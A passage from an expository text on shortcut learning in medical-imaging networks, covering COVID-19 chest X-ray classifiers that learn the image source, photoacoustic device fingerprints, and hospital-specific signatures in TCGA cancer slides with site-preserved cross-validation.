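The square left some lung visible at the edges, but hardly enough to explain such high scores. Other researchers have used blank image corners for the same purpose. The COVID-19 repository was the hardest of the four to recognise. With the largest square, the network correctly identified the source of only 88 of its 144 images. The AUCs were high mainly because the network almost never misclassified images from the other three sets as COVID-19 images.

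As a possible remedy, Maguolo and Nanni also tested the network on comparison sets it had not seen. They still hid the lungs, so a fair test should have given an AUC near 0.5. The AUC was 0.68 when the unseen set was NIH, 0.62 for CheXpert and about 0.4 for the children's set. The network had learned what NIH or CheXpert images look like and classified nearly everything else as COVID-19. The score for the children's set fell below chance because those images differed from the training comparisons even more than the COVID-19 images did. Researchers can check any test protocol by hiding the lungs, and the amount by which the AUC exceeds 0.5 is a minimum estimate of how much the source contributes.

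### Exchanging the sources

As with pneumonia, it takes a separate test to find out whether a diagnostic network uses the image source. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, trained a network on COVID-19 images from Germany and other pneumonias from NIH, all cropped to the area around the lungs. The AUC was 1.00 on held-out images from the same two sources, though there were only 30 of them. On images from elsewhere it was 0.38, which is worse than guessing, so something the network had learned was leading to wrong classifications.

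They then took both classes from the health system of one Spanish region, where the same team had prepared the files. The AUC was 0.96 on internal test data and 0.63 on external test data. Using a single region evidently removed only part of the problem. The pneumonia images still predated the pandemic, and hospitals may have changed their machines or settings in between.

Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, designed a more direct test using two datasets. In BIMCV, both classes came from the same 11 medical centres around Valencia, and every image had an RT-PCR result from the same day. In COVIDx, all the negatives came from one American pneumonia competition and the positives from five other repositories. They also built two hybrids by pairing the positives of each dataset with the negatives of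 the other. The table shows the range across four standard networks. Precision is the share of flagged images that belong to COVID-19 patients. Guessing would give about 0.5, since every test set had 300 images per class.

| Training images (positive / negative) | Test images (positive / negative) | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIMCV / BIMCV | BIMCV / BIMCV | 0.65–0.76 | 0.59–0.71 |
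| BIMCV / BIMCV | COVIDx / COVIDx | 0.58–0.82 | 0.57–0.72 |
| COVIDx / COVIDx | COVIDx / COVIDx | 0.96–0.98 | 0.77–0.87 |
| COVIDx / COVIDx | BIMCV / BIMCV | 0.56–0.61 | 0.44–0.55 |
| BIMCV / COVIDx | BIMCV / COVIDx | 0.94–0.98 | 0.98–1.00 |
| BIMCV / COVIDx | COVIDx / BIMCV | 0.30–0.44 | 0.42–0.80 |
| COVIDx / BIMCV | COVIDx / BIMCV | 0.98–1.00 | 0.84–0.94 |
| COVIDx / BIMCV | BIMCV / COVIDx | 0.10–0.32 | 0.04–0.08 |

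The sixth row shows most clearly what the networks had learned. Every Valencian image was positive in training but negative in the test. VGG19 detected 126 of the 300 patients with COVID-19, a sensitivity of 0.42. Its precision was 0.30, which implies about 294 false positives among the 300 Valencian patients without the disease. By the same calculation, the other three networks flagged roughly 95% or more of these Valencian patients. In the last row, the labels are reversed, and the networks missed 92% to 96% of the Valencian patients who had COVID-19.

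The fifth network, COVID-Net, was one of the first built specifically for this task. Dhont and colleagues could test only the published version, trained on COVIDx. Its sensitivity was 0.77 on COVIDx and 0.41 on BIMCV.

### Markers, position and contrast

The best-known study of which image features such networks use is *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021). They too found that a network learns to recognize the source when the positive and negative images come from different sources. To see which features the network used, they made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output, and trained generative adversarial networks, which produce artificial images that can show how the two classes differ in the data. According to Ben Ahmed and colleagues, the study showed that the networks relied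 on regions outside the lungs for most images. The networks also used the metal side markers.

Dhont and colleagues found that removing markers, though easy, is not enough. They set every pixel outside the lungs to zero before training and testing, but the four networks still had a precision of 0.95 to 0.98 on COVIDx and remained much worse on BIMCV. The researchers had already resized all the images and evened out their contrast. They attribute the remaining difference to overall pixel values, such as contrast and noise. Masking also leaves the outline of the lungs visible, so body shape may have helped the networks.

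Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found direct evidence that contrast and sharpness act as shortcuts in COVIDx. They took 46,894 normal chest X-rays, changed the contrast or the sharpness of a random half, and trained networks to recognise the changed images. Although these networks had not been trained on any COVID-19 cases, they separated the positive from the negative images in COVIDx with an AUC of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. In three collections curated by medical staff, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. The shortcut in COVIDx was therefore partly an instrument bias introduced by the choice of sources.

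Patient position is a likely shortcut even within a single hospital. Staff normally X-ray a standing patient from behind, but someone too ill to stand gets a portable X-ray from the front, in bed. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, warn that a network may associate severe disease with this view rather than with anything in the lungs. Unlike a source's typical contrast, the link between this view and severe illness exists in almost every hospital, so testing the network on images from elsewhere may not reveal the shortcut.

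### How widespread the problem was

Roberts and colleagues searched for articles published between January and October 2020 that used machine learning on chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. Of 2,212 search results, 319 were relevant on full reading, and 61 of those described their methods well enough to assess. The reviewers judged that none of the 61 models had potential clinical use. Sixteen of the articles used the children's X-rays as a comparison group. Forty-seven tested their models only internally, and 54 had a high risk of bias in at least one respect.

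The reviewers judged only the published evidence, so a model with a poor test may still work. They say they excluded several high-quality papers because the algorithms were not documented well enough. But a hospital has no reason to trust a model that is undocumented or has been tested only internally.

Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues (2021), in *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias*, reviewed datasets rather than models. They found 112 datasets with COVID-19 X-rays through a dataset search and 64 through an article search. Only nine came with enough information about their origin and patients for a detailed assessment of bias, and only three of those nine mentioned possible limitations.

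Researchers rarely used these nine datasets. Of 201 peer-reviewed articles, 68% used Cohen's repository, which Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues excluded because it is a collection of case reports. Doctors publish case reports to teach colleagues and tend to choose interesting cases, so the images do not represent any defined group of patients. The better datasets were rarely used partly because none of them appeared in an article before November 2020.

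### Duplicates and lost origins

About a third of the 201 articles used a dataset that someone had assembled from existing ones and released under a new name. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues call this a remix, and Roberts and colleagues call it a Frankenstein dataset. Remixes save time but cause two problems.

The first is data leakage, where the same image can end up in both training and test data. Cohen's repository, for example, contained a set of X-rays from Hannover that was also available separately. One team trained on the repository and used the Hannover set for validation. Kaggle, a website where anyone can publish data, had a dataset with the same cases as the repository, and other teams merged the two. Roberts and colleagues found an article whose supposedly external test set included both of its training datasets.

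A remixed dataset also makes it harder to trace an image's source. If its makers do not record the sources, a user cannot tell that the healthy images are of children, or that all the positive images came from one repository. Converting the files to ordinary image formats often removes the DICOM header, which contains details of the X-ray machine.

As recently as 2026, Masoomi, Al-Kandari and colleagues merged four public datasets from Kaggle, including Cohen's, in *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*. They excluded children and processed all images identically, but they checked for duplicates only through file names and similar information, and they acknowledge that resized or re-encoded copies may remain.

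In a much larger study of duplicates, Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, gathered 564,885 three-dimensional images, such as CT and MRI scans, from 1,034 public datasets. They reduced each scan to a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 points and recorded whether each point was brighter or darker than the scan's median, which gave a code of 4,096 ones and zeros. They counted two scans as duplicates if their codes differed in at most 100 places. Using this method with some dataset-specific adjustments and manual tracing, they found 118,487 duplicate pairs. Removing the extra copies would shrink the collection by 7.2%.

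If the 782 datasets from one platform are counted as one, there were 253 datasets, and 136 of them shared images with at least one other. One connected group contained 107 datasets. Many links were indirect: LiTS, a set of liver scans, is part of two larger collections, and a third collection includes both.

These figures are a lower bound. Kirchhoff and colleagues checked 1,000 pairs the method had flagged and found 989 true duplicates, but they also found 974 among 4,000 pairs it had not flagged. They conclude that nobody can reliably clean up a merged collection, and propose a short standard record of each dataset's sources, overlaps and processing. The study did not measure how much duplicates inflate test scores, and its percentages should not be applied to chest X-rays.

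### Networks that probably found signs of disease

COVID-19 may still show on chest X-rays in ways that networks can learn to detect. The best evidence comes from studies that took positive and negative images from the same hospitals over the same period. Zhang and colleagues compared a network trained on COVIDx with one trained on images from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group, where the positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals and months.

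| Trained on | Internal AUC | Wisconsin | BIMCV (Spain) | MIDRC (several institutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The network with the lower internal score did far better at every other site. Its AUC barely changed between Michigan, Wisconsin and Spain, which is hard to explain by one hospital's habits. Portable X-rays could still partly explain the result if COVID-19 patients were in bed more often than the other patients at all of these sites.

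*Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* (Castiglioni, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021), a small Italian study, largely avoids that objection, but only in its final test. The training data came from 500 patients at two hospitals in Lombardy. At the second hospital, the negatives came from the previous year, and only 16 of the 115 had been X-rayed at the bedside, compared with 87 of the 115 positives. The type of X-ray alone would separate those two groups with an AUC of 0.81. But the final test used 110 later patients from the first hospital, all with suspected COVID-19 and all X-rayed at the bedside, so the type of X-ray could not help distinguish positives from negatives.

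The AUC in that test was 0.81, with an interval of 0.73 to 0.87. The network detected 59 of 74 infected patients and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 36. Two radiologists, who saw only the images, each detected 47 infected patients; one wrongly flagged 8 patients and the other 5. The radiologists' results confirm that the images contain visible signs of the disease, and the network may have found more of them.

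In *Computer-aided diagnosis of chest X-ray for COVID-19 diagnosis in external validation study* (2023), a network classified X-rays as normal, COVID-19 or other pneumonia with 73.3% accuracy. Eight radiologists averaged 69.6% without its help, and with it they were significantly better at distinguishing COVID-19 from the other two classes. Masoomi and colleagues report 93.7% accuracy on 320 images from a hospital and its associated clinics in Kuwait. However, their task was easier than a doctor's, because they had excluded unclear diagnoses and mixed infections, and more than half of the patients were healthy, with a normal radiology report.

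A network's accuracy also depends on how ill the patients are. Maguolo and Nanni cite a Spanish dataset on which a network correctly classified 97% of severe cases, 88% of moderate ones and 66% of mild ones, but learned nothing useful about patients without symptoms. Public case collections probably contain too many severe cases, which would inflate the measured accuracy of even a network that relies on signs of disease rather than differences between image sources.

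I therefore estimate that networks of that period could realistically achieve an AUC between 0.7 and 0.8 when diagnosing COVID-19 from a chest X-ray alone. Scores above 0.95 on merged public data are poor evidence that they performed better than this.

### Harm shown and harm feared

A hospital group in Minnesota was among the few to run such a network on current patients. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *A Prospective Observational Study*, connected the network to the patient records of 12 hospitals in November 2020. It had an AUC above 0.95 on public datasets, 0.80 on images from the group's own hospitals in July 2020, and 0.72 and 0.76 at two other universities. In live use the AUC was 0.70 and did not change significantly over 19 weeks. The lower AUC in live use may be partly due to the choice of patients, since the live test left out everyone already known to be infected. The network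 also worked better on severe cases than on mild ones.

Sun and colleagues recorded the network's scores for research and did not study whether the scores changed anyone's treatment. They also write that, a year into the pandemic, no COVID-19 imaging model that worked across hospitals was in daily practice. A national COVID-19 screening centre did routinely use a system that looked for pneumonia in general. According to *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model*, this system moved abnormal X-rays to the front of the queue and shortened the wait for reports.

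Researchers have thus demonstrated harm only to the research itself, through inflated results and many models that no hospital could use. None of these studies documents a patient harmed because a COVID-19 network relied on a shortcut. The fear was that a network's errors would send infected people back to a shared ward or isolate healthy people with the sick. Staff would probably have noticed the crudest shortcuts quickly. All images in a single hospital come from the same source, so a network that recognises only the source would label nearly everyone infected or nearly everyone healthy. A network that relied on whether the X-ray was taken at the bedside would be harder to catch, because it would classify many of the sickest patients correctly and mostly miss people who were infected but still able to stand.

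## Photoacoustic scanners of one model that leave different traces

Buying the same scanner model for every hospital in a group may not prevent instrument bias. The machines in the X-ray studies mostly came from different manufacturers, but Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined four devices of one model in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. Each left a device fingerprint, a pattern of noise or distortion that identifies the individual machine. When device and disease were correlated in the training data, networks used the fingerprint to make the diagnosis.

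In photoacoustic imaging, a handheld probe sends laser pulses a few billionths of a second long into the skin. Molecules such as haemoglobin absorb the light, and the tissue around them warms, expands slightly and gives off a pressure wave, which ultrasound sensors in the probe record. A computer uses the arrival times to reconstruct a map of the absorbed light, up to several centimetres deep. Rietberg, Gröhl and colleagues explain in *Artifacts in photoacoustic imaging* (2025) that the strength of the wave depends both on how strongly the tissue absorbs light and on how much light reaches it, so images get darker with depth. Oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood absorb different wavelengths, so images at several wavelengths can show how well a muscle is supplied with oxygen.

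This makes peripheral artery disease an obvious use. Narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the legs, and many patients get calf pain when they walk. In *Derivation and validation of a non-invasive optoacoustic imaging biomarker*, Caranovic, Kempf and colleagues (2025) measured calf oxygenation after patients raised their heels until it hurt, and distinguished 26 patients from 25 healthy volunteers with an AUC of 0.95. Bender and colleagues used only scans taken at rest, when the difference is smaller. In the first group Caranovic and colleagues studied, oxygenation averaged 0.50 in patients and 0.56 in volunteers at rest, compared with 0.41 and 0.61 after exercise.

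Bender and colleagues had scans of 153 patients and 142 healthy volunteers from one hospital in Erlangen, Germany, all made on device 1 or device 2. They also recorded more than 45,000 images of plain water with devices 2, 3 and 4, and differences between those images cannot come from patients.

### Where the fingerprints come from

The probe touches the skin through a membrane with liquid behind it. The membrane absorbs some of the laser light and gives off a signal that appears above the skin in the image. The strength of this signal relative to the noise differed between devices, and two of the four had more transparent membranes than the others. The amount of liquid probably differed too. The skin lay at a median depth of 5.4 mm in images from device 1 and 7.1 mm in those from device 2.

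Laser energy varied with wavelength in a different way on each device. Less light at one wavelength darkens the image at that wavelength, which distorts the comparison between wavelengths that oxygen measurements depend on. Bender and colleagues first corrected every signal for the energy of its pulse. This evens out the brightness but amplifies the noise along with the signal where the laser was weak.

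Some of the noise is thermal. It comes from random fluctuations in the sensors and makes the image grainy, especially deep in the tissue, where little light arrives. One device had noisier sensors than another. A second type, which the researchers call complex parasitic noise, comes from electromagnetic interference and has a regular structure. It produced rings in the patient images from device 1 but not in those from device 2, which had better shielding around the laser.

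Faulty sensors leave streaks in the image. The probe has 256 sensors in an arc, and a single sensor's signal gives only the distance to the source of a sound, not its direction. The computer therefore spreads each signal over all points at that distance. The signals add up at the true source and largely cancel elsewhere, but they cancel less well if a sensor is dead or badly timed. Device 1 had four dead sensors. On device 2, every eighth sensor responded between 12.5 and 62.5 billionths of a second too early. Sound travels at most a tenth of a millimetre through tissue in that time, yet the streaks were easy to see.

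### What the corrections removed

Bender and colleagues tried to remove the fingerprints in five steps:

1. They shifted the signal of each early sensor until it best matched its neighbours' signals.
2. They separated the signals into mathematical components (by singular value decomposition) and used these to reduce the parasitic noise. They did this only for the outer 32 sensors on each side, because treating all the sensors also weakened the signal from the tissue.
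3. They averaged eight successive images at each wavelength to reduce random noise.
4. They replaced each dead sensor's signal with an average of its nearest working neighbours.
5. They shifted every image so that the skin lay at the same depth.

To measure what remained, they reduced the images to principal components, the patterns along which the images varied most, and kept enough of them to cover 80% of the variation. They then calculated how strongly these components depended on the device, using the normalised Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (nHSIC). For uncorrelated components like these, their formula simplifies to

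nHSIC = Σ λₖ rₖ² / √(Σ λₖ²)

where λₖ is the variance of component k and rₖ is its correlation with the device. The result is 0 if no component is correlated with the device. It is 1 only if all the variation lies in a single component that matches the device exactly.

The corrections lowered the nHSIC for the device from 0.440 to 0.189. The nHSIC for the disease barely changed, from 0.045 to 0.043, and Bender and colleagues take this as a sign that the corrections removed little information about the disease. I find that evidence weak, because a value so close to zero could not have fallen much.

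The remaining traces were enough to identify the device. A network trained on the corrected images of 160 people told the two devices apart with an AUC of 1.0 on 64 others. The AUC stayed at 1.0 when the researchers cut away everything above the skin. When they cropped the images to squares of 3 by 3 mm, about 1% of the full area, the AUC was 0.98 with all six wavelengths. A single wavelength gave an AUC of 0.74 (interval 0.60 to 0.85) on these squares and 0.89 on squares of 6 by 6 mm. The traces are therefore spread through the imaged tissue, and cropping cannot remove them.

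The nHSIC can fall by more than half while the network still makes no mistakes, because the formula weights each component by its variance. A faint but consistent trace therefore adds almost nothing, and a trace in the last 20% of the variation adds nothing. A network can learn to recognise a trace however little it contributes to the total variation, so a low nHSIC does not prove that a correction worked.

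### Measuring the link between device and disease

Bender and colleagues next trained networks to diagnose the disease from the corrected images. Each training set had 96 people, half of them patients and half of them scanned on each device. Only the way the diagnoses were divided between the devices changed. One training set looked like this:

| | Healthy | Diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Device 1 | 36 | 12 |
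| Device 2 | 12 | 36 |

The phi coefficient (φ) measures the correlation in such a table. It is

φ = (diseased on 1 × healthy on 2 − diseased on 2 × healthy on 1) / √(all on 1 × all on 2 × all diseased × all healthy)

which here gives (12 × 12 − 36 × 36) / √(48 × 48 × 48 × 48) = −1,152 / 2,304 = −0.5. The minus sign means only that the patients are mostly on device 2. With 24 people in every cell φ is 0, and with all the healthy people on device 1 and all the patients on device 2 it is −1. In the full Erlangen dataset, φ was only about 0.05, calculated from the published counts by sex (which add up to 292 people, not 295). The researchers had to create the stronger correlations by selecting people.

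If both devices and both diagnoses are equally common, predicting the diagnosis from the device alone can give an AUC of (1 + |φ|) / 2. At a φ of −0.5, that is 0.75, about as good as a diagnosis based on signs of disease in these images.

### What happened when the link changed

Bender and colleagues tested all the networks on the same 64 people, 16 for each combination of device and diagnosis. From the results in these four groups, they calculated what the AUC would be if the groups' proportions were different, and they list the values in their supplement. Each column below therefore covers the same people, with the groups weighted differently.

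| φ in training | Test φ = −1 | Test φ = −0.5 | Test φ = 0 | Test φ = +0.5 | Test φ = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| −0.25 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| −0.5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The network trained without a correlation scored about the same on all the test data. The score of the network trained at a φ of −0.5 fell from 0.94 to 0.34 as the correlation in the test data weakened and then reversed. A developer who compared the two only on internal test data, with the same φ of −0.5, would have missed this drop and picked the biased network, because it scored 0.82 there and the unbiased one scored 0.76.

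The AUCs in the last row are exactly what the device alone would give. The AUC of 0.50 at a test φ of 0 also implies that this network could not rank patients above healthy people on the same device. A network trained at the opposite extreme, +1, with all patients on device 1, scored 0.61 at a test φ of 0. By my calculation, it ranked everyone from device 1 above everyone from device 2, but still had an average AUC of about 0.72 among people on the same device. It had evidently learned something about the disease, but the difference between the devices affected its ranking more.

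For the network trained at −0.5, Bender and colleagues found that specificity was 0.50 higher on device 1 than on device 2 (interval 0.19 to 0.75), while sensitivity was 0.31 lower (interval −0.62 to 0.00). The network thus tended to predict "healthy" on device 1 and "diseased" on device 2, following the pattern in its training data. (The caption in the paper names the devices the other way round.) The network correctly classified 81% of the people who fitted that pattern and 41% of those who did not. A person with the disease would be more likely to go undiagnosed if scanned on device 1, and a healthy person would be more likely to have unnecessary further tests if scanned on device 2.

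At a training φ of 0, the gaps were −0.07 for specificity and +0.13 for sensitivity, and both intervals included zero. At a φ of −1, the network classified everyone scanned on device 1 as healthy and everyone scanned on device 2 as diseased.

The researchers also made heat maps of the regions that most influenced each network. Without a correlation, these regions lay mainly in the middle of the image, where the muscle is. As the correlation grew stronger, they moved to the noisy deep tissue and the area above the skin. At a correlation of −1, they formed an arc that matched the parasitic noise, which the second correction step had presumably not removed completely.

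### A fingerprint without a link did little harm

All these experiments used the same images with the same fingerprints, which were harmful only when they correlated with the disease. In the terms of Drenkow and colleagues, the corrections targeted the fingerprints' detectability and failed, while balancing the groups removed their utility.

In the network trained at a φ of 0, the early layers still reflected the device more than the disease, and the disease became more prominent only in the deeper layers. Bender and colleagues warn that this information about the device could matter if someone reuses the early layers for another task, in which device and label may be correlated.

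How easily a network can recognise the attribute also seems to matter. Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, ran a similar experiment with sex in place of the device. A network recognised sex from calf images with an AUC of only 0.75. When all the patients in the training data were men and all the healthy people were women, the diagnostic AUC was 0.21 lower on a balanced test set than on one with the same pattern. In the device experiment, it fell from 1.00 to 0.50. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different training sets and versions of the network.

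A correlation strong enough to matter can arise by chance in a small study. Suppose a clinic scans 15 patients and 15 healthy people and tosses a coin to pick one of two devices for each person. In about one in five such studies, φ will be at least 0.25 or at most −0.25. Even at a training φ of −0.25, the AUC in the table ranges from 0.87 to 0.59. Equal numbers of patients and healthy people do not prevent this, because the correlation depends on how many of each are scanned on each device.

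### How far two devices can carry the argument

With only 16 people in each test group, the estimates are imprecise. On balanced test data, the network trained at a φ of −0.5 had an AUC of 0.68 (0.57 to 0.79) and the one trained at 0 had an AUC of 0.77 (0.64 to 0.88), so the harm is uncertain. With the correlation fully reversed, the intervals did not overlap (0.16 to 0.54 and 0.59 to 0.95). The researchers tuned the training settings only for a φ of 0 and reused them for the other networks, which may have put those at a small disadvantage.

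They repeated the experiment with a transformer, a different type of network, and reported the same pattern. However, the supplement's AUC table for the transformer is identical to the first network's to the last digit, so it gives no separate estimate of the size of the effect.

A more serious limitation is that the two devices in the disease experiment were different versions of the model. Device 2 had the CE mark, which a product needs for sale in Europe, and device 1 did not. They also differed in their membranes, sensor coating and shielding. Devices 1 and 3 are the most similar in the supplement's hardware list, but device 3 scanned none of these patients and device 1 was not part of the water tests. It is still unknown whether a network could tell apart two identical devices.

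The two devices were probably also used in different clinical studies. The scans came from three studies at the hospital. Knopp and colleagues used data from 147 people in two of them, all scanned on a CE-marked device, which closely matches the number of people scanned on device 2. If device 1 was used only in the third study, a network could also have told the devices apart by that study's patients or by how its staff held the probe. The water tests show that the hardware differs, but not that hardware alone accounts for the AUC of 1.0. This matters less for the disease experiment, because a network that recognises the study is also taking a shortcut.

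### One device that changes over time

A researcher who uses only one device avoids differences between machines, but the device can change over time. Sensors fail, membranes get scratched or dirty, and technicians install new software or replace parts. If a clinic scans its patients in spring and its healthy volunteers in autumn, any such change between the two sets of scans is correlated with the diagnosis.

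Suppose a sensor fails halfway through a study. The clinic scanned 40 of its 50 patients before the failure and 40 of its 50 volunteers after it. With "before" and "after" in place of the two devices, φ is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50) = 0.6. The presence or absence of the streak from the failed sensor would then predict the diagnosis with an AUC of 0.80, and an internal test would not expose the problem.

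Bender and colleagues raise this danger but did not test it. Measurements of drift in photoacoustic devices are only partly reassuring, because they concern signal strength. *Performance evaluation of mesoscopic photoacoustic imaging* describes repeated scans of a phantom, a test object that does not change, on a device that takes finer, shallower images. The signal varied by 1.2% within a session, by 4.1% when staff removed and replaced the phantom, and by 9.6% over 25 days, with no significant trend. *OpenQPAIData* reports an intensity error of under 5% for an animal research scanner from the manufacturer of the Erlangen devices. A single dead sensor among 256 would hardly change the signal strength, but could still leave a streak that a network can recognise.

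Regular scans of a phantom can reveal such changes if someone checks the noise and streaks as well as the brightness. Mammography departments image the same phantom daily or weekly, and *Inter-phantom variability in digital mammography* notes that the variation they find mainly reflects the machine. The surest protection is to scan patients and volunteers over the same period, with the two groups interleaved. Caranovic and colleagues scanned everyone on one device within ten weeks, which left little time for it to change. In a longer study, researchers can use the scan dates to calculate φ between the diagnosis and the half of the study in which each scan was made.

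## Cancer tissue slides prepared in different laboratories

A laboratory prepares cancer tissue before a scanner images it, whereas a photoacoustic scanner records the patient's body directly. Each laboratory has its own protocols and habits, so slides from two hospitals can look different even if the same scanner images them.

The laboratory first preserves the tissue, either by soaking it in formalin and embedding it in paraffin wax or by freezing it. Freezing forms ice crystals that tear small holes in the tissue, while formalin and wax shrink it, so the two methods leave different textures. A technician then cuts a slice a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. Thicker slices take up more stain and look darker. The usual stains are haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most other tissue pink. The exact colours depend on the stain recipe and how long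 the slice stays in each bath. A scanner then digitises the slide. Its calibration changes the colours again, its resolution limits the fine texture, and its sensor adds noise. JPEG compression then blurs detail and can leave faint square blocks.

In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (2021), Howard, Dolezal and colleagues studied how these traces affect networks trained on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of over 20,000 digital slides. More than 140 hospitals, companies and tissue banks supplied the samples. Many teams have both trained and tested networks on TCGA, often to predict things a pathologist can't read from a slide, such as a mutation or whether the cancer will progress.

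These outcomes vary between hospitals. Among the larger contributors of breast cancer slides, the patients' age, ancestry, hormone receptor status and TP53 mutations all differed significantly. Only two hospitals had a majority of patients whose disease progressed within three years. A network that recognises the hospital can therefore use it as a shortcut to predict any of these.

### Recognising the hospital

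Howard and colleagues trained networks to identify which hospital a slide came from using small squares of tumour from the image. The slides came from over 3,000 patients with six kinds of cancer. The average AUC for telling one hospital from the rest ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for clear-cell kidney cancer.

The usual remedy is stain normalisation, which recolours each slide to match a reference slide. Reinhard's method shifts and stretches the colour values until their mean and spread match those of the reference. Macenko's method first converts the brightness I of each pixel into an optical density, −log(I / I₀), where I₀ is the brightness of bare glass. On this scale the effects of the two stains add together, so software can estimate how much of each stain a pixel contains and recolour the pixel using the reference slide's stain colours.

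Howard and colleagues could still identify the hospital after every form of normalisation they tried, with an average AUC above 0.85. Conversion to greyscale lowered the AUC most. Normalisation corrects colour but leaves texture largely unchanged, and the texture measures still differed more between hospitals afterwards than any of the simple colour measures. Very small areas may also retain texture, since Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis of Cancer*, could classify crops of only 20 by 20 pixels.

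A network's output can reveal which hospital a slide came from, even if the network was never trained to identify hospitals. In *Biased data, biased AI*, Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023) passed 8,579 TCGA slides from 141 sites through two networks of the same design. DenseNet121 had been trained to classify everyday photographs, and KimiaNet to distinguish cancer types in TCGA. They then used a small classifier to predict the site from each network's output. For the 24 largest contributing sites, it was right 70% of the time with DenseNet121 and 86% with KimiaNet. It almost always recognised slides from one company, Indivumed, which have a distinctive purple tone.

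Dehkharghanian and colleagues conclude that KimiaNet had learned to use the site as a shortcut to the cancer type. This is plausible, because 57 of the 141 sites had supplied only one type. They also ruled out that KimiaNet's output revealed the site merely by identifying the cancer type, because it revealed the site better within each type too. But the 16-point difference doesn't prove that KimiaNet used the shortcut, because any network trained on tissue probably represents stain and texture in more detail than one trained on everyday photographs, whether or not it uses them for diagnosis.

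A slide's source also affects image search software, which pathologists use to find past cases that resemble a new one. Dehkharghanian and colleagues searched a set of 40 prostate cancer slides, ten of them from Pittsburgh, for the five closest matches to each Pittsburgh slide. By chance, about 12 of the 50 results would have come from Pittsburgh, but 43 did.

### Site-preserved cross-validation

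In cross-validation, researchers divide their data into several parts, called folds, and train one network for each fold, which they leave out of training and use as the test set. If they divide the slides at random, nearly every hospital appears in both training and test data, and the test rewards a network for recognising it. Howard and colleagues propose keeping each hospital whole:

1. Count the patients with each outcome at every hospital.
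2. Divide the total for each outcome by the number of folds. This gives the target for each fold.
3. Assign every hospital to exactly one fold, choosing the assignment with the smallest error, which is the sum of (patients in the fold − target)² over all folds and outcomes. Optimisation software can find it.
4. Train on all folds but one, test on the remaining fold, and repeat until every fold has served as the test set. Then average the AUCs.

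Here is an invented example with three folds, 60 patients with a mutation and 240 without, so that the targets are 20 and 80.

| Hospital | With mutation | Without mutation | Fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 35 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 45 | 1 |
| C | 18 | 22 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 58 | 2 |
| E | 12 | 60 | 3 |
| F | 8 | 20 | 3 |

Every fold meets both targets, so the error is zero. Pairing A with C and B with D would also keep each hospital in a single fold, but one fold would have 33 mutations and another 7, for an error of 1,396. A network trained on a random split could learn that hospital C's stain goes with a 45% chance of the mutation and hospital D's with a 3% chance. In the zero-error split, neither stain appears in the training data when the network is tested on fold 2.

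Howard and colleagues compared the two kinds of split for 58 outcomes, and the AUC was 0.069 lower on average when hospitals were kept apart. Networks could predict 56 of the outcomes better than chance with hospitals mixed, but 20 of those were no longer predictable with hospitals kept apart. The table shows some of the larger drops.

| Outcome | Cancer | AUC, hospitals mixed | AUC, hospitals kept apart |
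|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Progression within three years | Squamous lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Progression within three years | Head and neck | 0.614 | 0.548 |
| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| RNF43 mutation | Colorectal | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| ALK gene fusion | Lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |

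Performance fell much less for outcomes with a known basis in the tissue, including tumour grade, hormone receptors in breast cancer and microsatellite instability (a sign of faulty DNA repair) in colorectal cancer. The same was true of some mutations, including TP53 in three cancers. Some of the mutations that became unpredictable were rare, and Howard and colleagues acknowledge that chance may explain part of those drops. Stain normalisation helped somewhat. With Macenko's method, 17.5% of the predictable outcomes became unpredictable when hospitals were kept apart, compared with 35.7% without normalisation.

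A further test examined whether the networks used the hospital to predict ancestry. The University of Chicago was the only hospital where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry (17 of 20). Networks trained on a mix of hospitals that included Chicago wrongly predicted African ancestry for its patients more often than networks trained without its slides. This would be expected if the networks were using the hospital as a shortcut, but the errors involve only the three patients without African ancestry.

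### When hospitals cannot be kept apart

The method fails if one hospital supplied nearly all the cases of a class. If hospital A had 50 of the 60 mutations in the example, one network would train on only the other 10, and the remaining two tests would have those 10 between them. If A had all 60, one network would train on none, and the other two tests would have no AUC because they would contain no mutations to rank. Howard and colleagues came close to this with microsatellite instability. One organisation had supplied most of the samples with a known result, so one fold contained over three quarters of the patients. They achieved an even split for 32 of the 58 outcomes, but seven splits were badly uneven, all in colorectal cancer.

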